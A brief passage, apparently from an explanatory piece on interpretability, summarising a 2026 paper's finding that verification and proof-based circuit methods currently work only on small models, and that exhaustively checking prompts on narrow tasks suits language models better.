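*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) similarly concludes that verification and a related approach, which uses an explanation of a model to prove a minimum accuracy, currently work only on small models, and that neither identifies a unique correct circuit. The input guarantee is also less suited to text than to images, because most small changes to a token's internal representation don't correspond to any real word. For language models, checking every prompt in a small, precisely defined task is the more practical way to avoid sampling error.
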